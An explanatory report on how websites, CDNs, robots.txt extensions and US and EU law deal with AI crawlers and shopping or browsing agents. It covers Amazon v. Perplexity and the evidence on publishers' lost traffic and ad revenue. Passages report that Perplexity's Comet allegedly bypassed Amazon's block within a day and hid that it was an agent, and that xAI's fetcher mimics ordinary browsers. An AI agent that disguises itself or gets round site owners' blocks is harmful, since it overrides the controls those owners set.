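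The companies interpret the signal differently. According to Sasson, Google will treat it as a refusal of Google-Extended, a setting that covers both training and grounding in its Gemini apps. A site that objects only to training will therefore also become less visible in Gemini's answers. Microsoft is adding a separate setting for grounding. Deutscher (2026) writes in *Google, Anthropic and others to support new AI crawling opt-out standard* that site owners can use this setting to stop Microsoft's services from requesting a page to answer a user's question, and that OpenAI plans similar controls. If OpenAI adds them, it will give site owners some of the control over user-requested fetches that it denies them through robots.txt.

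### Storing, quoting and clicking

Cloudflare's own extension to robots.txt, Content Signals, comes closer to the dispute over fetches. Lee and Becker added a field called "use" in July 2026, so that a file can now contain:

```
User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes,ai-train=no,use=reference
Allow: /
```

The field has three levels. Under "immediate", a bot may interact with a page but may not store or reuse anything. Under "reference", it may index the page, quote an excerpt and link back. Under "full", it may summarise and reproduce the text.

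Taken literally, these levels would restrict fetches a good deal. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all store pages, which goes beyond "immediate". A chatbot that summarises the dehumidifier review goes beyond "reference", the level Cloudflare adds for customers who let it manage their robots.txt. Many of those customers may not realise that they have asked assistants not to summarise their pages. The signals are only requests, though, and few sites use them yet. Mehri and colleagues found Content-Signal lines of any kind on 26 of their 569 sites.

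None of these signals helps the shop whose checkout is off limits to every bot. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose a separate file for browsing agents, agent-permissions.json, with rules about what an agent may do on a page. In their format, the shop could write:

```
{
  "verb": "click_element",
  "selector": "#place-order",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true }
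}
```

An agent may then press the order button only after a person confirms. The owner can also limit how often an agent presses a button, add instructions in plain English, such as a ban on messaging other customers, or direct agents to a data feed so they don't have to click through pages. A rate limit would presumably apply to each agent separately, so it wouldn't help a restaurant when a thousand diners' agents are watching for the same table.

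Marro and colleagues suspect that many agents would follow such rules if sites published them. The record of robots.txt gives some reason for doubt, but a company gains little by obeying a file that tells its agent to stay out. With the new file, a shop could let agents in and block only those that break the rules. Marro and colleagues accept that this arrangement won't appeal to every site, especially those that depend on people seeing advertisements.

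### What Cloudflare blocks

A site owner who doesn't want to rely on a company's goodwill can have the CDN refuse the request. Cloudflare (2026) sorts AI bots into three classes, Search, Training and Agent (which includes user-directed fetches), and lets customers block each class on all pages, only on pages with advertisements, or nowhere. The defaults it introduced on 15 September 2026 keep agents off pages with advertisements. These defaults were for new domains, but free customers who had not changed their settings were also due to move to them, according to Search Engine Journal.

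If the dehumidifier review site uses these defaults, ChatGPT-User can no longer open the review, regardless of OpenAI's position on robots.txt. Claude-User can't either, although Anthropic says it would have obeyed a robots.txt request to stay away. xAI's fetcher may well get in, because its requests look like those of ordinary browsers and many come from internet providers' networks. Unless Cloudflare can recognise such requests by other means, the block mainly affects companies that identify their fetchers.

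Lee and Becker had planned to apply the strictest rule to crawlers that serve both search and training, so any customer who blocked training would also have blocked Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's main crawlers. They hoped this would push the companies to run separate crawlers for search and training.

Cloudflare dropped the plan on the day it was due to take effect. Its *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an "Accountable" designation and a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Customers can now choose "Disallow AI Training", which lets the combined crawlers in for search but asks their operators not to train on what they collect. *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google and Apple already honour such requests. Microsoft plans to follow the robots.txt rule from early 2027. Cloudflare still blocks crawlers it considers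 opaque, according to *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026).

Cloudflare has therefore gone back to asking these three companies instead of blocking them. Its customers' choices help to explain why. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of Cloudflare's sites block search crawlers, though many more block AI training. Few owners would have wanted a setting that lost them their search traffic.

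The arrangement leaves Google in a better position than its rivals. The review site's defaults stop ChatGPT from fetching the review for a user, but Googlebot can still collect it for search. Lee and Becker themselves describe Google's search as a "full answer engine" that responds on the results page. Google lets site owners opt out of its AI answers separately, through Search Console, but an owner who doesn't know this could block every agent and still lose readers to a summary on Google.

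## Whether the law lets a site refuse an agent its customer sent

A site can use its CDN to block an agent without going to court. The law matters when the agent gets in anyway, as Perplexity's Comet did at Amazon. Amazon sued, which led to the first ruling by an American appeals court on whether such an agent breaks anti-hacking law. Amazon lost at that stage, but the ruling does not require it to let Comet in.

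### From the first complaint to the injunction

Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to keep its agents out of the shop about a year before it sued. Perplexity agreed, but started sending them again when it released Comet, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). Amazon alleges in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version that bypassed it within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of refusing to operate openly and told it to stop at once in a formal letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025).

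Amazon sued in a federal court in California in early November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar state law. Amazon argued in its complaint that a trespass is no less unlawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025).

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies during a lawsuit. It barred Perplexity's Comet assistant from customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. Chesney found that Amazon would probably win because Perplexity had the customers' permission to enter their accounts but not Amazon's. The order never took effect because the courts suspended it while Perplexity appealed (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026, *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*). On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and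 eight other western states, cancelled the injunction.

### Why the court held that the user had entered

Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or went beyond the access it had, and thereby obtained information. It also had to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The Ninth Circuit needed to consider only whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all. The answer depended on how Comet works, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini sets out in detail. If a customer wants a dehumidifier, the exchange goes roughly like this:

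1. The customer asks the assistant to find a quiet dehumidifier on Amazon.
2. Comet, running on the customer's computer, requests a page, and Amazon's server sends the page to that computer.
3. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as to open the second product.
5. The assistant carries out the instruction in Comet, which requests the next page from Amazon.

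Perplexity's servers exchange messages with the customer's computer but never with Amazon's. The court used the Supreme Court's definition of access, which is entering a computer system or part of one. Under that definition, Perplexity's servers had not accessed Amazon's systems.

Amazon's better argument was that Perplexity entered Amazon's computers through the assistant, because Perplexity's servers chose where to click. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser that fills in a saved address. The court sided with Perplexity and held that the customer enters the computers with the assistant's help. It noted that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, that "whoever" means a person, and that the assistant is a tool.

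That last point means only that the assistant itself can't break the law. "Whoever" also includes companies, and a company can break in with a tool. It is harder to tell who was using the assistant. Either answer seems possible, because the customer chose the task and Perplexity's servers determined the clicks.

The court also relied on the rule of lenity in choosing the customer. Under that rule, judges read an ambiguous criminal law in favour of the accused, and it applies to the CFAA because the Act carries criminal penalties as well as allowing private lawsuits. If Perplexity were breaking in, its customers might be guilty of helping, and the court doubted that Congress had meant to make criminals of people who shop with an AI browser. The result is easier to accept on this ground than on the meaning of "whoever".

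Amazon's claim under Californian law failed for the same reason, although that law also covers "causing to be accessed". The court reasoned that liability still depends on who causes the access, and that the customer did, even though a company that tells a browser what to click could plausibly be said to cause it.

### Harm and the public interest

Amazon also had to show that it would suffer harm that money could not later repair. It argued that the assistant might miss the best price or product and so spoil the experience of shopping on Amazon. The court found this abstract, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), and thought that customers would blame the assistant they had chosen to use. It also found Amazon's evidence of a security risk limited. That finding concerned what Amazon had filed at the start of the case and does not mean that agents are safe. A shop with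 records of agents compromising accounts would have a stronger claim.

In weighing the public interest, the court wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Supporters of open access make the same argument, but it mattered here only because the court had already decided that Perplexity was probably not breaking these laws.

### The earlier cases

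The greatest obstacle for Perplexity was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a service that used people's Facebook accounts with their permission. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the court held that Facebook could withdraw Power's access anyway, and that Power broke the CFAA by continuing after Facebook sent it a formal letter demanding that it stop. Amazon had sent Perplexity a letter too. The 2026 judges distinguished the case because Power's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook. They added that the 2016 court had mostly discussed authorisation and had assumed access.

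Two other rulings had already narrowed the CFAA. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to see information do not violate the law by using it for an improper purpose. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit found that collecting data from public profiles probably does not count as access "without authorization". The dehumidifier review is open to everyone, so its owner could expect little help from the CFAA, even against an agent that connects directly from a company's servers.

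*Amazon v. Perplexity* extends this trend to password-protected accounts, but only where the agent works through the customer's computer. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the result but notes that it did not overturn *Power Ventures*, as some had hoped it would.

### What the ruling leaves open

The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that they did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. The judges also left open whether a company that controls its agent more closely might count as the one entering Amazon's site.

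The most important open question is whether the law lets a site refuse agents that run in the cloud, such as OpenAI's dots. When a dot opens a shop's page, the request comes from a computer that OpenAI provides, so the main fact that helped Perplexity in court is missing. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns developers that such agents carry more risk. OpenAI could still argue that the customer is entering the site with a rented computer, but *Power Ventures* would be a much closer precedent.

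The ruling gives companies a reason to build more agents that run on customers' own computers, the kind sites find hardest to recognise. Google's labelled cloud agents may be more exposed to a lawsuit than Comet, which conceals that it is an agent.

According to FindLaw, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban on 10 September. The lawsuit continues in the lower court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that contradicted what its own servers showed. If that statement was about how Comet's requests reach Amazon, the accusation could undermine the fact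 that decided the appeal. Constantin also says the new complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law.

### Contract

In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit said that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. The *hiQ* case shows how useful such terms can be to a site. After hiQ's success under the CFAA, a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

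Amazon's position is less simple because its customers agreed to its terms and Perplexity may not have. Amazon could close customers' accounts or sue them, but few shops want to sue customers over purchases. It could instead accuse Perplexity of tortious interference, which here means inducing customers to break their agreements. The Ninth Circuit did not rule on such a claim.

Whether a site's terms forbid an agent also depends on their wording. SiliconANGLE quotes Amazon's ban on "data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools". A customer could argue that this is aimed at people who copy the catalogue and doesn't cover an assistant that buys one dehumidifier. That argument is harder to make against eBay, which explicitly bans "buy-for-me agents".

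A site's contract claim is much weaker when anyone can open the page without logging in. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit held that a link to the terms on each page does not bind visitors who had no reason to notice it. In 2024 a federal court in California ruled against Meta in its case against the data company Bright Data, finding that the terms of Facebook and Instagram did not forbid Bright Data from collecting public information while logged out.

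Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on the ruling below McCarthy's article, is uneasy about relying on contract because if every site wrote its own rules, people could unknowingly break one and face serious legal consequences for ordinary browsing. But he also asks why the law should not support a site that states its wishes as clearly as Amazon did, and he expects no easy answer.

### Trespass to computers

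American law has long allowed people to sue over interference with their movable property, a claim called trespass to chattels, and sites have used it to protect their servers. In 2000 eBay used it to stop Bidder's Edge, an auction comparison company, from sending eBay's site about 100,000 requests a day. These were at most about 1.5% of the requests eBay received, but the judge feared that other companies would do the same and slow the site down.

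California's Supreme Court set a stricter test in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former Intel employee had emailed criticism of the company to thousands of its employees. The court found no trespass, because the emails had caused annoyance and lost working time but had not damaged Intel's computers or impaired how they worked.

On this test, a shop has almost no claim over an agent that opens 15 pages and buys a dehumidifier. A site that a large number of agents has knocked offline has a good claim if it can show who sent them. The thousand diners whose agents all watch for a cancelled table fall between these cases. Together they might overload the restaurant's booking page, but each diner's share of the load would be tiny. If the page stayed up, the restaurant could complain only that people can't find a table, which is not a harm to its computers.

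### Copyright

Copyright protects the way a reviewer describes a dehumidifier but not the machine's price or its noise level in decibels. An agent therefore copies little protected material when it compares prices, but much more when it reproduces most of a review.

Courts must also decide who made the copy, a question that arises over access too. Goldman compares *Amazon v. Perplexity* with an older case about Cablevision, a company that recorded television programmes on its own equipment when customers pressed a button. The court held that the customers made the recordings. An AI company could similarly argue that the user makes the copy when it fetches a page at the user's request. That defence is less convincing when the company keeps the page and uses it to answer other people's questions, because those people never asked for the first copy. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic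 and xAI reuse pages in this way.

Summaries are also in dispute. In November 2025 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss a claim by *The Atlantic*, *The Guardian* and other publishers that summaries by the AI company Cohere copied too much of their articles. The judge decided only that the claim was plausible enough to continue. The claim may succeed for summaries that follow an article closely, but a shopper who learns only that the third machine is the quietest has received a fact, which copyright does not protect.

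### Whether ignoring robots.txt counts as breaking a lock

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) separately forbids getting around a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. If robots.txt were such a measure, a fetcher that ignored it might break the law even if the copying itself were lawful.

Ziff Davis, the publisher of *PCMag* and *Mashable*, argued in its case against OpenAI that robots.txt controls access to a site under the DMCA. A federal judge in New York rejected this argument in December 2025, comparing robots.txt to a sign asking people to keep off the grass, which doesn't control access to the lawn. The ruling seems right. Under the DMCA, a measure controls access if getting in requires information or a process that the owner has approved, such as a password, and a program needs nothing of the kind to get past robots.txt.

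A barrier that actually stops software is different. Goldman recalls that in 2007 Ticketmaster won a preliminary injunction against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy seats in bulk, partly because the software got past Ticketmaster's CAPTCHA. An agent that solves a CAPTCHA to read an article could fall under the same rule, though its maker might argue that the user was entitled to solve it and the agent only helped. After *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a court might well ask again who solved the CAPTCHA.

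In the European Union, robots.txt can have more legal effect. EU copyright law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the owner has reserved that right, and for online works the owner can do so in a machine-readable form. A publisher can therefore use robots.txt to help remove an AI company's legal permission to copy. The rule was written with large-scale analysis in mind, and it is less certain how it applies when an assistant reads one page for one person.

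### Competition rules for Google

A publisher that blocks Google's combined crawler disappears from search, so it may be unable to refuse the crawler in practice even if it has every right to. Regulators in Britain and the EU have taken up this problem under competition law, which limits how a dominant company may use its position.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025, which lets the CMA set rules for Google's conduct. In January 2026 the CMA proposed that publishers should be able to keep their content out of AI Overviews (the summaries Google shows above search results) and out of the training of AI models beyond search. The proposal also dealt with how Google credits publishers in its AI answers. A setting in Google's Search Console now gives site owners some of this control.

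In December 2025, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether Google used publishers' pages for AI Overviews and AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, without paying the publishers fairly or letting them refuse and still keep their access to search. Opening an investigation doesn't mean the Commission has found a breach, and such cases have no fixed deadline.

A right to refuse AI Overviews would help the dehumidifier review site only if people then clicked on its link. If Google summarised a rival's review instead, the site might keep its place in the search results below the summary and still lose the reader. The CMA's proposal and the Commission's investigation concern Google's use of what its crawler collects, so neither would decide whether the site must admit a ChatGPT agent that a reader has sent.

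### What a site may still do

The Ninth Circuit refused to order Perplexity to stay out, but it did not order Amazon to let Perplexity in. Amazon could still use technical barriers, and it blocked Muse less than two months later. A shop may also limit the number of requests, ask for a second proof of identity at login, or require a person to confirm each order. It can take these measures without winning a lawsuit, but it must either recognise the agent or make every customer pass the same check.

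Barriers may also help in court. Ropes & Gray reads *Van Buren* as giving the strongest protection to information behind a clear technical gate, and a site has better evidence against an agent that breaks through a gate than against one that ignores a notice. Sheridan and colleagues advise retailers to keep records of their warnings, their blocks and attempts to get around them. They also suggest saving old versions of product pages. If a customer complains that a dehumidifier is louder than promised, the shop can show what its page said and what the agent may have got wrong.

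A shop can set explicit rules for AI agents in its terms and have customers tick a box to accept them. The terms could ban all agents, or they could allow agents that identify themselves, forbid them to store passwords, and make the customer responsible for what they order. A customer who has accepted that responsibility will find it harder to dispute a charge by blaming the agent.

The review site has fewer choices because its readers don't open accounts. Requiring accounts would give it both a technical gate and a contract, but many people who arrive from a search engine would leave instead of signing up.

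## Whether agents take away the visits that advertising pays for

The review site keeps its pages open because it needs people to see the ads on them. Warnings that agents will end this income often mix up different losses. Akamai writes that AI agents reduce publishers' page views and ad revenue, but its example is someone asking ChatGPT to summarize the day's news. A newspaper loses that reader whether ChatGPT opens its site or answers from an index.

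In the earlier example, a visit to a page with four advertisements brought in two cents. AI can affect those two cents in three ways:

- A shopper reads an answer that names the quietest dehumidifier and never opens the review.
- An assistant opens the review for the shopper, but no advertisement loads.
- An agent opens the review in a real browser, the advertisements load, and the advertisers pay although nobody saw them.

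A site loses money when a reader no longer visits, but the advertiser bears the loss when it pays for an advertisement that nobody sees. If an agent fetches a page without loading an advertisement, the site loses its two cents only if the shopper would otherwise have come in person. Adding these fetches to the number of lost readers therefore counts some of the same money twice.

### Answers that replace a visit

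The best evidence on lost readers concerns Google's AI Overview summaries. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,065 American users of Chrome on desktop computers, who installed an extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for one group, while for another it removed every overview and moved the ordinary results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

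Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overview averaged 0.38 clicks to other sites per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose overview the extension had removed. 72% of searches with the overview led to no clicks to other sites, compared with 54% without it. The two groups behaved alike when a search triggered no overview, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. Agarwal and Sen later reported a 39.8% reduction in clicks.

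People didn't search more often to make up for the clicks they skipped. Averaged over all searches, including those without an overview, the loss of clicks was about 15%, and it would grow if Google showed overviews more often. Almost all of the loss came from overviews at the top of the page, and those lower down made no difference. But Google doesn't position overviews at random, so the type of question may explain part of that contrast. The experiment didn't cover phones.

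Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, studied what happened to Wikipedia. Google made overviews standard in the United States in May 2024 but did not begin to do so in the European Union until 2025. They therefore compared about 500,000 English articles with the German versions of the same articles. Average monthly visits from search engines changed as follows:

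English: 3,559.1 / 4,222.1 = 0.843

German: 556.8 / 624.5 = 0.892

English relative to German: 0.843 / 0.892 = 0.945

English articles lost about 5.5% of their search visits relative to German articles, and 4.8% relative to French ones. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at roughly 100 million visits a month. The method assumes that English traffic would otherwise have followed the same trend as German and French traffic, as it did in the months before May 2024.

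The two studies are more consistent than they look. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if American readers accounted for the whole loss, they made about 14% fewer search visits, which is close to the average in the experiment. The match is partly coincidental, because Google was still changing how often overviews appeared and introduced them in other countries during 2024.

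Some sites may gain. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that Reddit had more comments and more commenters after overviews arrived. Google has a data agreement with Reddit, and its overviews link to Reddit unusually often.

Few people follow the links inside an overview. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for the Pew Research Center. People clicked a cited source on about 1% of visits to pages with an overview, though the study counted only the first three sources. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no overview. Chapekis and colleagues don't claim that overviews caused this difference, but it remained after they allowed for the length and wording of the search. In the later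 experiment, links inside overviews received about 8% of all clicks, too few to make up for the lost visits.

Publishers' own reports are consistent with this but are weaker evidence about the cause. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey of premium publishers whose referrals from Google search over eight weeks in mid-2025 were a median of 10% lower than a year earlier. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. More than two of those three years came before AI Overviews were a standard part of Google search, so something else must explain part of the fall.

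### Pages crawled for each visitor sent

Cloudflare publishes a crawl-to-refer ratio, the number of pages a company's bots request for each visit that its services send to a site. SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026) collects the monthly figures:

| Company | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 111 | 295 | 4,049 |
| OpenAI | 1,308 | 255 | 782 |
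| Anthropic | 47,778 | 1,913 | 484 |
| Google | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Training crawlers, which send no visitors back, made up about 80% of AI crawling in the year to August 2025, according to PPC Land. A company that stopped collecting training data for a month would improve its ratio of crawls to referrals without sending websites any more readers. Perplexity's ratio of 4,049 therefore does not mean that it has taken 4,049 readers from other sites.

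Cloudflare's count also misses some visitors because it recognises a referral by the Referer header, in which the browser names the site the visitor came from. In October 2026, ChatGPT's links mostly stopped passing on this header. SEOmator could detect the change on its own site because ChatGPT also tags the addresses it links to. Tagged visits rose 48% from September to October, while the share with the header fell from about half to almost none. OpenAI's ratio for October is therefore too high. Chowdhury (2026) notes in *terms.txt* that native apps often omit the header too.

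Anthropic's crawl-to-click ratio has improved the most. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* put it at 286,000 in January 2025. That September, Anthropic said it could not confirm Cloudflare's figures and that its new search feature was sending rapidly growing traffic (Dataconomy, 2025). The later figures support its claim about growing traffic. SEOmator credits the improvement to referrals and says the companies aren't crawling less, but in its own data ClaudeBot's share of crawler traffic fell from 19.5% in July to 11.8% in October, so less crawling may explain part of the recent improvement.

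Each source's share of referrals is more useful to a publisher than the ratio. In October, Google supplied 91% of the referrals that Cloudflare counted, Claude 0.40% and ChatGPT 0.17%. ChatGPT's share had reached 0.90% in July, before its links stopped sending the referrer header. Even 0.90% is small compared with a 15% loss of clicks from Google.

### How much of this involves browsing agents

Almost none of the measured loss comes from browsing agents. The experiment, the Wikipedia study and the Pew data all concern answers on Google's own page, and most of the crawling counted in the ratios is for training or search. Browsing agents' share of page views is probably too small to explain losses of this size, even allowing for hidden agents.

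A third group in Agarwal and Sen's experiment comes closest to testing more capable assistants. The extension sent these people to Google's AI Mode whenever they searched. Many left the group or installed other software to get around the change. Those who remained clicked through to publishers much less often than people using ordinary search, but they may have been unusually keen on AI. AI Mode also only answers questions and does not shop.

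An agent could still take more human visits from the review site per errand than an overview does. A person may open a review to check an overview, but has little reason to open one after an agent has ordered the dehumidifier. No one can use agents' page views to work out how many human visits the site lost, because an agent might open 15 pages for a person who would have read three, or for one who would never have compared machines.

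### Agent visits on which no advertisement loads

The tests by Chen and colleagues suggest that an assistant fetching the review would miss any advertisement that needs a script. If the site wrote an advertisement into the text itself, the assistant would receive it but could leave it out of the summary.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) suggests that a site could attach an advertisement to its content for the assistant to display beside its answer. The review site would be paid because a person would see the advertisement. But the paper concedes that AI companies have little reason to do this, especially when they sell their own advertising. It suggests either a revenue-sharing deal or a rule like those requiring television distributors to carry certain broadcasters.

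Some advertising has moved into the tools that agents use. Agents often reach these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a model to ask an outside program, called a server, for information such as product prices. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) examined 101,363 open MCP servers and found evidence of advertising on 579, or 0.57%. Most of the advertisements whose source they could identify had been added by the server's operator, who earns the commission. Only 9.3% carried an explicit label such as "sponsored". The count is a minimum because it excludes servers that require a login, but the market is still tiny. The money also goes to the server's operator, which may not be the site that tested the products.

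### Whether agents notice and click advertisements

A browsing agent that uses a real browser may load the review's advertisements and even click them. Stöckl and Nitu (2025), in *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?*, built a hotel booking site with a banner and sponsored listings, then gave four agents ten tasks each, such as booking a cheap romantic holiday. Each agent tried every task ten times. In a second version of the site, the banner was an image with a button on top. The table gives the number of clicks in 100 runs:

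| Agent | Text banner | Sponsored listing | Image banner | Sponsored listing beside image banner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 0 | 27 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 12 | 18 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29 | 3 | 47 | 4 |
| OpenAI Operator | 47 | 20 | Not reported | Not reported |

These rates are far higher than advertisers would expect from people, but the banner offered a discount on a romantic hotel to agents looking for romantic hotels. When asked for something cheap, the agents chose the cheapest hotel in at least 90% of runs. They seem to have treated the banner as another offer to consider.

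*Machine-Readable Ads* (Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, found that agents responded much less to banners. The researchers copied an Austrian newspaper's site and added several kinds of advertisement. They then tested the first three agents in the table in 120 runs, asking them to subscribe or enter a competition. The agents clicked a strip marked "Order Now" 79 times and a "Subscribe" link at the top of the page 40 times, and once went straight to the subscription page's address. They never clicked the side banners, although these led to the same page. When the researchers laid a proper button over each banner, the agents used the left one in every run.

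The difference probably comes from the page's code. The agents in the follow-up relied heavily on that code and could easily miss an image without a labelled button. Operator works from screenshots, but it also ignored the side banners and went to the link at the top. An advertiser could therefore attract more agents by labelling buttons clearly, though this might not serve the agents' users. When entering a competition required a purchase, GPT-4o and Claude bought a subscription every time, and Gemini did so in 70% of runs.

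These models are well over a year old, and current agents may behave differently. Later experiments have mostly tested shopping rather than repeating the newspaper study. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), a "Sponsored" tag made agents less likely to choose a product, while an "Overall Pick" tag made them much more likely to. The newer experiments that Pouryousef and colleagues review also found that labels, list positions and promotional wording change what agents choose. On this evidence, agents respond to advertising, but mainly to text relevant to the task.

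### Advertisements charged for but not seen

An advertiser who pays per impression is charged even if the agent ignores the advertisement. The advertising industry calls advertisements shown to software "invalid traffic" and tries to remove them from the bill. The Media Rating Council, an American body that sets standards for measuring audiences, divides invalid traffic into two kinds. Routine checks, such as lists of known bots and data-centre addresses, can catch "general" invalid traffic. "Sophisticated" invalid traffic looks more like human traffic and takes closer analysis to find.

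These categories are older than browsing agents and don't fit them well. A routine check should catch an agent that runs in the cloud, such as Google-Agent, by its name or address. If the filter works, the advertiser doesn't pay, and the review site earns nothing for the page it served. Comet should pass the same check because it resembles ordinary Chrome on a home computer. Unless its behaviour reveals it, the advertiser pays for an ad that nobody saw.

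Many advertisers also require an advertisement to be visible. Under the Council's rules for ordinary display advertising, at least half of it must be on screen for one second. This test measures the advertisement's position in the browser, so it can't show that a person was looking. But the agents in the newspaper experiment never scrolled past the second screenful, so advertisements further down would have failed the test.

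Publishers don't really gain from agent impressions that filters miss. Suppose 1% of the impressions on review sites go to agents and advertisers learn of it. A buyer who would pay $5 for a thousand human views would then offer about $4.95 for a thousand impressions. All the sites, including those that agents never visit, would earn slightly less per human reader. If agents became common and filters could not detect them, the discount would be much larger.

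Treating every agent as invalid traffic would also discard some useful advertising. In the hotel experiment, GPT-4o's 59 clicks on the text banner led to 56 bookings. Stöckl and Nitu ask how to measure advertising when more of its "users" are automated. One answer is to charge advertisers per sale, since a hotel that pays a commission on each completed booking has little reason to care whether the click came from a person. This would suit a review site that earns commissions, but not a newspaper that sells impressions beside articles, because it has no sales to charge for.

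### Whether the lost visits mattered

Agarwal and Sen found no evidence that overviews send publishers better visitors. With and without overviews, people who clicked were equally likely to leave quickly and spent about the same time on the site. Google has argued that overviews do send better visitors, who have already learned the basics and click because they want more. If overviews remove 39.8% of clicks, each remaining click would have to be worth about 66% more for publishers to break even on those searches.

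The same result suggests that the visits publishers lost were not all worthless. If overviews had mainly removed people who wanted one fact and left at once, the remaining visits should have been longer on average. They weren't, so the lost readers were probably much like the ones who still came. Even a short visit can earn the full two cents if the advertisements load.

Visitors sent by chatbots may be worth more to a site than visitors from Google, though the experiment did not test this. A shopper who has discussed dehumidifiers with ChatGPT may well be ready to buy one. But if chatbots sent 1% of a site's referred visitors, each would have to bring in more than fifteen times as much revenue as an ordinary visitor to make up for a 15% loss of clicks from Google. Advertisers who pay per impression are unlikely to pay that much more for these visitors.

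The claim that publishing was already in trouble has more truth to it. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, tracked 30 newspaper sites and found that total visits dropped in early 2023, more than a year before overviews appeared. That early fall was in direct visits, from people who typed a newspaper's address or used a bookmark, while visits from search held steady until May 2024. German Wikipedia articles lost 11% of their search visits in the months after May 2024 even though they had no standard overviews, but part of that loss may be seasonal.

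However, older intermediaries didn't always take readers away. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite studies showing that publishers' traffic fell when Google News was unavailable in Spain. But Google News mainly sent people to articles, whereas an overview can answer their question without a visit to the article. Ad blockers are a closer comparison, since a site loses no advertising income when an agent replaces a reader who used one. For all other readers, earlier losses make a further 15% loss harder for sites to absorb.

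### What happened to publishers that blocked AI bots

Large publishers have been the quickest to block AI crawlers. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) cites figures that about 25% of the thousand most popular sites block them, compared with about 10% of the top million. Of the 30 newspapers Zhao and Berman studied, about three-quarters disallowed an OpenAI crawler in robots.txt at some point, mostly from mid-2023.

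The newspapers blocked at different times, so Zhao and Berman could compare those that had just done so with those that did so later or never. Visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of a block. Two services that estimate web traffic gave similar figures, as did a panel that records households' browsing, so the fall was probably not only in visits by bots. But even the most precise estimate is compatible with a loss anywhere between 1% and 13%, and the household figure is also compatible with no loss.

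The fall may not have lasted, since the estimates were no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. It also seems to have been limited to large publishers. In a wider group of 500 news sites, the 50 largest lost about 7%, those ranked 51 to 100 showed a smaller and uncertain loss, and the rest showed none.

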